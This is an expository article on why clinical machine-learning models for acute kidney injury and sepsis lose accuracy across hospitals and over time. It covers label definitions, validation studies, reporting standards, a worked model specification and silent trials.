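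The LSTM trained on data that ended 72 hours before onset had an AUROC of 0.928 at its original hospital, 0.631 at a second Korean hospital and 0.599 in Boston. Frequency cannot explain this drop. At the same threshold, the model correctly raised no alert for 88% of controls at its original hospital but for only 12% in Boston, where it would have alerted staff about almost every patient.

A model can rank patients by risk about equally well in groups that differ greatly. In *A simple real-time model for predicting acute kidney injury in hospitalized patients* (2019), Simonov, Ugwuowo and colleagues trained a model at one Connecticut hospital and tested it there and at two others with the same records software. Across the three hospitals, 11% to 19% of patients developed AKI and 12% to 23% needed intensive care. The AUROC was broadly stable, averaging 0.73. In Swiss intensive care data, Lyu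 and colleagues applied models trained on men to women, and vice versa, and found no problem after correcting for how common AKI was in each group.

### Two hospitals that both "use KDIGO"

Suppose hospital A has creatinine results from before admission and hourly urine volumes. Hospital B has neither, so its researchers use the first creatinine result in hospital as the baseline and ignore urine. Researchers at both hospitals can truthfully write that they defined AKI by the KDIGO criteria. Those at hospital A would exclude the invented patient because he arrives with AKI, while those at hospital B would date his onset to hour 60.

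Now suppose that the same 1,000 patients went through both hospitals and that a model gave them exactly the same predictions:

| Group | Patients | Label at A | Label at B | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived with AKI, creatinine rises further | 30 | Excluded | Case | 20 |
| Arrived with AKI, no further rise | 70 | Excluded | Control | 30 |
| New AKI by creatinine | 100 | Case | Case | 60 |
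| New AKI by urine output alone | 200 | Case | Control | 120 |
| No AKI | 600 | Control | Control | 60 |

At hospital A, 180 of 240 alerts are correct, or 75%. At hospital B, 80 of 290 are correct, or 28%. The share of controls with a false alert rises from 10% to 24%, and the AUROC of the alert, treated as a yes-or-no sign, falls from 0.75 to 0.69. The patients and the predictions are identical at both hospitals, but a team that saw only these scores would probably conclude that the model had failed to generalise.

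Real comparisons usually combine such a change with others. The Berlin researchers, for example, had to infer infection without microbiology results, so the fall in their sepsis model's AUROC reflects both model failure and a changed label.

### Three AKI models outside their own hospitals

Wainstein, Flanagan and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review of externally validated machine learning models for predicting acute kidney*, injury, looked for models that predict KDIGO-defined AKI in general hospital patients and that someone had tested on new patients. They screened 889 studies published up to July 2022 and found three. All three models update their predictions during the stay, but they differ in most other ways:

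| Model | Outcome | Baseline creatinine, in order of preference | AUROC at new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, neural network | Any AKI within 7 days | Lowest in the 2 weeks before admission; lowest from 90 to 180 days before; admission value | 0.84 (0.90 for stage 2 or worse) |
| Chicago, boosted trees | Stage 2 or worse within 48 hours | Admission value | 0.85 and 0.86 |
| Kansas, boosted trees | Any AKI within 48 hours | Latest value before admission; first value in hospital | 0.60 to 0.75 (0.68 to 0.80 for stage 2 or worse) |

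The Seoul and Chicago models kept most of their accuracy. The Chicago model, by Koyner and colleagues, had an AUROC of 0.87 at 48 hours in its original test. In *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score for Acute Kidney Injury*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2020) tested it on about 500,000 admissions and found similar accuracy at the hospital that supplied the training data and at other hospitals.

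Using the admission value as the Chicago baseline may have helped, because almost every hospital has that value. A rule that prefers earlier results works differently depending on how good a hospital's outpatient records are. Three models are too few to test this idea, and the two Seoul hospitals belong to the same university, which could also explain their similar results.

The Kansas model's AUROC fell the most at other hospitals. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury prediction* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUROC for stage 2 or worse acute kidney injury (AKI) of 0.84 on held-out patients from the same years at the source hospital, and 0.70 across five other US health systems combined. For any AKI, it fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

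Differences in drug codes were part of the cause. The model's second most important predictor of stage 2 or worse AKI was a specific code for injected vancomycin, an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys. All five new systems also gave vancomycin but recorded it under other codes, so the model could not detect its use. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, caused a subtler problem because it had opposite associations with AKI at two of the sites.

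Song and colleagues also trained the same algorithm on local data at each new system. At one of them, the original model had an AUROC of 0.71 for any AKI and the local model had 0.83. Both used the same labelling rule, so the original model had missed patterns in the local data that the algorithm could learn. For predictions over 24 hours, the original model scored between 0.66 and 0.81 at the new systems, and the local models scored between 0.83 and 0.89.

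To warn hospitals of such losses in advance, the researchers measured the distance between the two hospitals' predictors and fitted a line to the fall in AUROC:

fall in AUROC = −0.018 + 0.344 × distance.

A distance of 0.2, for instance, implies a fall of about 0.05. With the 13 most important predictors, the correlation between distance and fall was 0.95, although it rests on only a few sites. When the researchers repeated the analysis with other source hospitals and algorithms, the average slope was 0.257 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.44). The distance also doesn't reflect how each hospital labels AKI. Hospitals A and B have identical patients, so a distance based on predictors they both record would be zero, and the formula would predict none of the fall.

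### DeepMind's approach, from veterans to Michigan

DeepMind did not release its AKI model, and 94% of the veterans in its training data were men. Cao (2024) therefore rebuilt a simpler version in *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*. The veterans' computing system lacked the hardware to train a neural network efficiently, so Cao's team imitated DeepMind's alternative version, built with gradient-boosted trees. They trained it on veterans from 118 hospitals and tested it on other veterans and on patients at the University of Michigan, half of whom were women. Among veterans, the rebuilt model reached an AUROC of 0.82 for any AKI within 48 hours, compared with 0.89 for DeepMind's own trees, so the results concern DeepMind's approach more than its model.

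The team then updated the model by adding ten rounds of trees trained on Michigan patients to the original 160:

| Outcome within 48 hours | Original, veterans | Original, Michigan | Updated, Michigan | Updated, veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AKI | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.852 | 0.818 |
| Stage 2 or worse | 0.774 | 0.655 | 0.818 | 0.759 |
| Stage 3 or worse | 0.834 | 0.798 | 0.872 | 0.823 |
| Dialysis | 0.950 | 0.956 | 0.935 | 0.936 |

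The original model ranked patients by their risk of any AKI slightly more accurately in Michigan than among veterans, but it was much less accurate in Michigan for AKI of stage 2 or higher. A small amount of local training more than made up that difference but slightly reduced accuracy among veterans, so a single model may not be best for both groups.

The model's worse performance for women was harder to explain. For stage 3 or worse, its AUROC among veterans was 0.71 for women and 0.84 for men. Updating the model with Michigan patients narrowed the gap in Michigan, to 0.86 for women and 0.89 for men, but among veterans the figures were still 0.69 and 0.83. This suggests that having too few women in the training data was not the only cause.

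Cao then resampled the Michigan women to resemble the female veterans in age, race, kidney disease and heart failure. The updated model still scored 0.86 on them, which suggests that the lower score among female veterans reflects differences in care rather than those four characteristics. But the test set had only 3,119 female veterans, with very few severe cases among them. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.69 score is wide, from 0.63 to 0.75, but still well below the men's result.

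The AKI label may also have differed between the two systems. Both used the KDIGO creatinine rule and preferred a baseline from before admission, but the counts imply that 28,710 of 278,813 veterans (10.3%) already had AKI when they arrived, compared with 585 of 165,359 Michigan admissions (0.4%). The Michigan figure seems implausibly low for a large referral hospital. Many Michigan patients may have had no earlier result, in which case their first value in hospital became the baseline and almost none of them could be labelled as having AKI on arrival. Differences in how the two systems timed admission and the first blood test could also have contributed.

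The chronic disease inputs also differed. For veterans they came from the previous year's codes, but in Michigan they came from the current stay's codes, which could include diagnoses made after the prediction time. The loss of performance for stage 2 or worse therefore has several possible causes. The success of local training does not show which were responsible, because the ten new rounds also used Michigan's labels.

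Even within the veterans' system, the AUROC for any AKI ranged from 0.62 at one hospital to 0.99 at another. Some hospitals had only a few dozen test patients, so chance accounts for part of the range.

### One hospital over a decade

A model can also lose accuracy without leaving the building. The clearest example concerns sepsis. Yang, Karstens and colleagues, in *AI Gone Astray*, trained models on MIMIC-IV patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later years. They imitated the inputs of two commercial products, one with more than 40 kinds of data and one with only age and vital signs. These are the AUROCs for sepsis six hours ahead:

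| Model and inputs | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, broad inputs | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Neural network, age and vital signs | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Logistic regression, broad inputs | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

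In October 2015, the hospital switched to the next version of the international diagnosis codes. A network trained on the old codes could not use the new ones, and its AUROC fell almost to chance. Removing the codes prevented most of that fall. The AUROC of logistic regression fell by about 0.08 with or without the codes, so something else had changed as well.

One possible explanation is the label, which depends partly on when staff take samples for microbiology. Over the decade, staff took fewer samples in the first ten hours of intensive care, while antibiotic use barely changed. The average labelled onset moved from hour 9 to hour 12, although the labelling program stayed the same. Patients may have been falling ill as early as before, with the later samples delaying the recorded onset. Doctors whom Yang and colleagues interviewed suggested that mergers with other hospitals had brought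 in different patients, which could also have altered the sampling.

AKI models have shown smaller declines over shorter periods. The Kansas model's AUROC for any AKI was 0.76 on patients from 2017 and 2018, compared with 0.78 on held-out patients from its training years. The AUROC of Hourani and colleagues' model was 0.04 lower in later Boston patients, but the patient mix had also changed, with the share of prediction windows from the neurology unit rising from 14% to 49%.

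AKI labels can change in similar ways when a hospital tests creatinine more or less often, and they could change again once hospitals adopt the KDIGO 2026 draft.

### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. They first keep the model and its predictions fixed and label the new hospital's patients in more than one way. They then keep one label and train the same algorithm on local patients, testing both models on the same held-out group. Here is an invented set of results:

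| Model | Test patients | Label | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Old hospital | Old hospital's rule | 0.85 |
| Original | New hospital | New hospital's rule | 0.74 |
| Original | New hospital | Old hospital's rule | 0.79 |
| Trained locally | New hospital | Old hospital's rule | 0.83 |

The AUROC appears to fall by 0.11 on transfer. Relabelling recovers 0.05 of this without changing the model. Training on local data recovers another 0.04, which reflects differences in codes, measurement habits or treatment. The remaining 0.02 may arise because the new patients are harder to rank or their records contain less information.

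If the new hospital lacks the data to apply the old labelling rule, researchers can instead relabel the old hospital's patients without using urine output or earlier creatinine results. If the original model's AUROC then falls at the old hospital too, the change in labels can explain part of the drop at the new one.

The test has to compare the same patients under each label, because changing the baseline also changes which patients count as having AKI on arrival and are therefore excluded. Researchers can score the patients eligible under both rules and report the others separately. The local training set should also be about as large as the original one, because training on too few patients will make the recoverable loss look smaller than it is. Adding records from other hospitals does not always help. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) predicted death in eICU hospitals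 and found that extra training data from elsewhere could lower accuracy at the hospital of interest.

Existing AKI studies contain parts of this test. Song and colleagues kept the labelling rule fixed and retrained. Cao did the same with the ten added rounds. In their sensitivity analyses, Hourani and colleagues included creatinine-based and urine-based AKI as separate outcomes, which is close to the relabelling step.

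### When two databases share the same errors

A good result at a new hospital is weaker evidence than it seems if the same program labelled both sets of patients. Hourani and colleagues report that a single KDIGO program, written for MIMIC, produced all the labels in their study. The program uses a rolling minimum as its baseline. If a woman's creatinine is normally 0.8 mg/dL but is already 2.4 when she arrives, and then slowly falls, the program never detects AKI unless her urine output is also low. This is true whichever database holds her record.

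A model trained on such labels can learn that a high but falling creatinine means a low risk of AKI. When researchers test the model on the second database, the program mislabels patients in the same way, so the low prediction counts as correct. The agreement shows that the model can reproduce the program's output on new patients, but not that the patients labelled as controls had healthy kidneys.

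The test in the Northeast was also not fully external, because the training data included data from other eICU hospitals and so already reflected how that database records urine, drugs and blood tests.

Kidney specialists could find the error by reading a random sample of records at the new hospital, including those of patients with low predicted risks, without seeing the program's labels or the model's scores. If they judged that 10 of 100 controls had AKI on arrival, the researchers would know that the label was wrong, even if the AUROC had held up. Adding a third database labelled by the same program would not reveal the error.

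## Writing the choices down and testing them

Kidney specialists who find a wrong label in a sample of records still have to trace it to the rule that produced it, and published articles often give too little detail for that. *ACES* (Xu, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier attempt to rebuild the patient groups of MIMIC-III studies from their written descriptions. More than half the time, the groups could not be rebuilt reliably, and the largest discrepancy was 11,767 patients.

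### Checks on the extraction program

The guide by Albu and colleagues covers more than 40 problems that arise when researchers extract hospital data for repeated predictions. It groups them under cohort definition, outcome definition, predictors and data cleaning. Several of its recommendations are easy to apply to AKI.

One approach is to extract all patients' full admissions and outpatient visits, and apply the exclusion rules afterwards. Hospitals may file a blood test from the day before admission under an outpatient visit. A program that extracts only inpatient data would miss that test, which for some patients may be the only earlier creatinine result.

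Researchers can also test the outcome program on awkward cases, because two people who code the same written definition will often produce different programs. The invented patient makes a good test record. With his pre-admission value as the baseline, the program should return an onset at hour 1. With his first value in the unit as the baseline, it should return hour 36 if urine output counts and hour 60 if it doesn't. Researchers can add a patient with a rise of exactly 0.3 mg/dL and one with no recorded weight.

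Albu and colleagues also recommend a replay test to detect information from the future. Researchers run the program on a complete stay and keep the row for one hour, such as hour 54. They then delete everything that reached the record after hour 54 and run the program again. The two rows for that hour should be identical, but they will differ if, for example, the program fills an empty hour with the next measurement.

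Researchers should avoid correcting data errors by hand. If someone changes a creatinine of 11 to 1.1 in the training data, the model will still receive 11 when a similar typing error happens on the ward. An automatic rule that treats implausible values as missing can run both on the training data and on the ward.

### Definition files and shared pipelines

ACES is a program that builds a training set from a short text file, which other researchers can read and reuse. The file first names the relevant events and the codes that identify them in one particular database. It then defines time windows in terms of those names. A hospital with private data can replace the codes, keep the windows and run the same task without sharing any records. The middle column describes the example that Xu and colleagues print, and the last is a possible version for AKI:

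| Part of the file | Death in hospital | AKI on the second day |
|---|---|---|
| Named events | Admission, discharge, death | ICU admission, discharge, death, AKI onset |
| Trigger | Each hospital admission | Each ICU admission |
| Input | Everything up to hour 24, with at least five entries | Everything up to hour 24, with no AKI onset |
| Gap | Hours 0–48, with no discharge or death | None |
| Target | From hour 48 to the next discharge or death | Hours 24–48 |
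| Label | Death | AKI onset |

The printed example is itself flawed, because its input ends at hour 24 but it keeps only patients who are still in hospital at hour 48. If the model is meant to predict at hour 24, nobody could apply that rule, since they wouldn't yet know which patients would stay. The file does not prevent this mistake, but a reader can find it there in a minute, which is rarely possible with a methods section.

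A definition file can also omit a choice. Events in ACES are simple conditions on single entries, whereas identifying AKI requires comparing several results. Another program would probably have to calculate the onset first, and the file would then contain only the words "AKI onset", not the baseline used to calculate it. Researchers therefore need to publish the labelling program too. They could avoid writing their own by using an existing one such as *pyAKI*, which its developers checked against expert annotations.

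Yet Another ICU Benchmark (YAIB), by van de Water and colleagues, standardizes more of the process. It translates intensive care databases from the US, Switzerland and the Netherlands into common variables, selects the patients, creates the labels, and trains and tests the models. According to the page for *YAIB cohorts*, the part that prepares the data, the standard AKI task is to predict every hour whether AKI will occur within six hours.

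Shared code makes models easier to compare, but its users also adopt its assumptions. YAIB uses the lowest creatinine of the past seven days as the baseline and assumes a weight of 75 kg if none is recorded. A 50 kg woman who steadily passes 30 ml of urine an hour produces 0.6 ml/kg an hour, which is above the KDIGO limit. If her weight is missing, the program divides by 75, gets 0.4 and labels her as having AKI. A 120 kg man who passes 45 ml an hour produces only 0.375 ml/kg, but if his weight is missing, the program calculates 0.6 and misses his low output.

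Every study that adopts the AKI task repeats both errors in every database. Shen and colleagues reused the framework's cleaning and exclusion rules to predict death, and *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) extends the framework to train larger models.

Software and database versions also belong in the record. The *YAIB cohorts* page warns that bug fixes in the underlying package may slightly change the published patient groups. *Toward the standardization of big datasets of urine output for AKI analysis* (Hasidim, Klein and Ben Shitrit, 2025) states which releases of the database and the code it used. Its release of MIMIC-IV had 73,181 ICU stays, and someone rerunning the code on the current release would start with 29% more.

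### What the reporting standards require

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), one of two international standards for studies of this kind, provides a 27-item checklist for reporting prediction models and replaces the 2015 version. Researchers who follow it report who was eligible, how and when they measured the predictors, how they defined the outcome and over what time horizon, and how many participants had the outcome.

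The *TRIPOD+AI* checklist has no separate item for the prediction time, the observation window or the gap. A sentence such as "we predicted KDIGO-defined AKI within 48 hours in adult ICU patients" gives the outcome, horizon and population, but dozens of different training sets could fit that description. *TRIPOD+AI* is a reporting standard, so a study can follow it fully and still be poorly designed. The scoring system in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) has the same limit because it measures how complete a report is.

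*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging a study's design, including the quality of the model's development and the risk of bias in its evaluation. It covers participants and data sources, predictors, outcome and analysis. The tool has 16 questions on development and 18 on evaluation, according to a guide of the same name by Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026). Assessors consider, for instance, whether the exclusions were appropriate and whether the predictors would be available when someone uses the model. An assessor using these questions would catch a discharge code among the predictors. Assessors are more likely to disagree about a 48-hour minimum stay or a back-calculated baseline, because they have to decide what is appropriate for AKI.

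### A specification for an AKI model

The following example is detailed enough for two programmers to produce nearly the same training set. Other choices would also be defensible.

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Show ICU doctors which patients without AKI are likely to develop it within a day |
| Patients | All ICU stays of adults, including repeat stays, with no minimum length |
| Exclusions | Long-term dialysis or a kidney transplant, if recorded before the prediction time |
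| Prediction times | Hour 6 after ICU admission and every 6 hours until AKI, death or discharge from the unit |
| Observation window | The previous 24 hours, plus all creatinine results from the past year |
| Time stamps | For predictors, when the entry reached the record; for the outcome, when staff took the sample |
| Gap and prediction window | No gap; onset after the prediction time and up to 24 hours later |
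| Baseline | Mean creatinine from 7 to 365 days before hospital admission, otherwise the first value of the hospital stay, with a column for which one applies |
| Creatinine criterion | At least 0.3 mg/dL above the lowest result of the past 48 hours, or at least 1.5 times the baseline, after rounding to two decimals |
| Urine criterion | Below 0.5 ml/kg in each of six consecutive hours, by measured weight; unknown if the weight or the volumes are missing |
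| Dialysis | Onset when a first session starts, if neither criterion came earlier |
| Patients who leave the unit | Follow their creatinine on the ward until the prediction window closes |
| Deaths before AKI | Label "no", and report their number |
| Unknown labels | No onset found, no creatinine result and no usable urine record in the prediction window; report the range of possible scores |
| Forbidden predictors | Diagnosis codes from the current stay, total length of stay, anything calculated from later entries |
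| Data split | By patient, with the most recent patients kept for the test |
| Software | Release of the database, version of the code and date of extraction |

Writing the rules down exposes cases that nobody had thought about. Suppose the baseline is the invented man's first value and urine output doesn't count. At hour 60, staff take his decisive blood sample and the model runs. The laboratory reports the result at hour 63. By the label he already has AKI at hour 60, so the row is neither a case nor a control, but his doctors don't know that yet, so to them the model's output would be a prediction. The researchers could score such rows separately as "present but not yet known". They should record their decision in the table before they train anything.

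### Eight versions of the task

Writing the choices down does not settle which baseline is best or whether brief low urine output should count. Researchers can repeat the study with other reasonable choices to see how much their conclusions change, which is called a sensitivity analysis. Combining two baselines, two prediction horizons, and case definitions with and without urine output gives eight versions. The extra computing need not take long. Xu and colleagues extracted each of their nine example tasks for about 48,000 MIMIC-IV patients in three to six minutes, though they used a large server.

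The table below shows invented results for 1,000 patients present at hour 24, with a separate model trained for each version. The fourth column gives the invented man's label.

| Baseline | Urine counted | Horizon | The man | Eligible | New AKI | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-admission | Yes | 24 hours | Excluded | 600 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Pre-admission | Yes | 48 hours | Excluded | 600 | 30% | 0.78 |
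| Pre-admission | No | 24 hours | Excluded | 800 | 8% | 0.82 |
| Pre-admission | No | 48 hours | Excluded | 800 | 14% | 0.80 |
| First value | Yes | 24 hours | Case | 650 | 22% | 0.81 |
| First value | Yes | 48 hours | Case | 650 | 32% | 0.79 |
| First value | No | 24 hours | Control | 880 | 10% | 0.86 |
| First value | No | 48 hours | Case | 880 | 16% | 0.84 |

Researchers also need to report each version's calibration, number of unknown labels, alerts per patient per day and share of AKI patients warned at least six hours ahead. They have to score every version the same way.

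In this example, each doubling of the horizon lowers the AUROC by 0.02, so the horizon has little effect on ranking. Each horizon still needs its own alert threshold.

The baseline is more of a concern. Without urine output, using the first value as the baseline raises the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86 at 24 hours, but also makes 80 more patients eligible. The researchers should rescore that model on the 800 patients who are eligible under both baselines, using the labels from the pre-admission baseline. If its AUROC falls back to about 0.82, the gain probably came from patients who arrived with AKI and from labels that were easier to predict. If it stays at 0.86, the model trained with the first value ranks the same patients better.

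The versions with and without urine output may be predicting AKI in different patients, so their similar AUROCs don't make them interchangeable. In *Algorithm-based detection of acute kidney injury according to full KDIGO criteria*, which covers 13,755 cases after heart surgery, urine output alone determined the highest stage in 75% and creatinine alone in 13%. For stage 2, urine output alone accounted for 91%. Some of these patients may also have reached a lower stage by creatinine, so dropping urine output would not remove all of them, but it would change the severity of most.

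A direct check is to compare which patients the models flag. Suppose each model flags the 60 patients it ranks at highest risk among the 600 who are eligible in every version. If two models share 52 of the 60, doctors would see almost the same list, so the choice of label has little practical effect. If they share only 25, the models serve different purposes, and doctors have to decide which patients they want flagged.

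Researchers should name the main version before running all eight and report the other seven beside it, rather than publish whichever has the highest AUROC. In this example, the version with the highest AUROC uses the first value, leaves out urine output and has a 24-hour horizon. It is the only version that labels the invented man a control at hour 24, although his urine output falls below the limit six hours later.

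### Running the model unseen

All of these checks use old records. A *silent trial* runs the model on live data but hides its predictions from staff. The researchers store each prediction and score it once the outcome is known. Hiding the predictions keeps them from affecting the outcomes used to score the model. If doctors acted on the alerts, they might prevent some of the acute kidney injury that the model correctly predicted, and those alerts would look false.

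Dutta and colleagues evaluated Epic's second sepsis model in a silent trial, which did not interrupt nurses. The model was less accurate in intensive care (an AUROC of 0.76 per prediction, against 0.84 overall).

A silent trial also tests how data reach the model. Albu and colleagues explain that a live system has to repeat the extraction and preparation steps that produced the training data, either on a schedule or whenever a new result arrives. Researchers can store the inputs with each prediction, rebuild the same rows from the database a month later and compare the two. If 600 of 10,000 predictions changed, and most of those involved creatinine results that had reached the live system late, the researchers would know that their training data had the wrong time stamps. They could then correct the time stamps and retrain the model before anyone relied on it.

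Small trials leave a lot of uncertainty. A unit with 1,200 admissions a year, 20% of them with new AKI, would see only 40 cases in two months. If the model caught 30 of the 40, its sensitivity would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%. Even a much longer silent trial could not show whether the alerts help patients. To find out, researchers have to show the alerts to some staff and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose staff do not see them.
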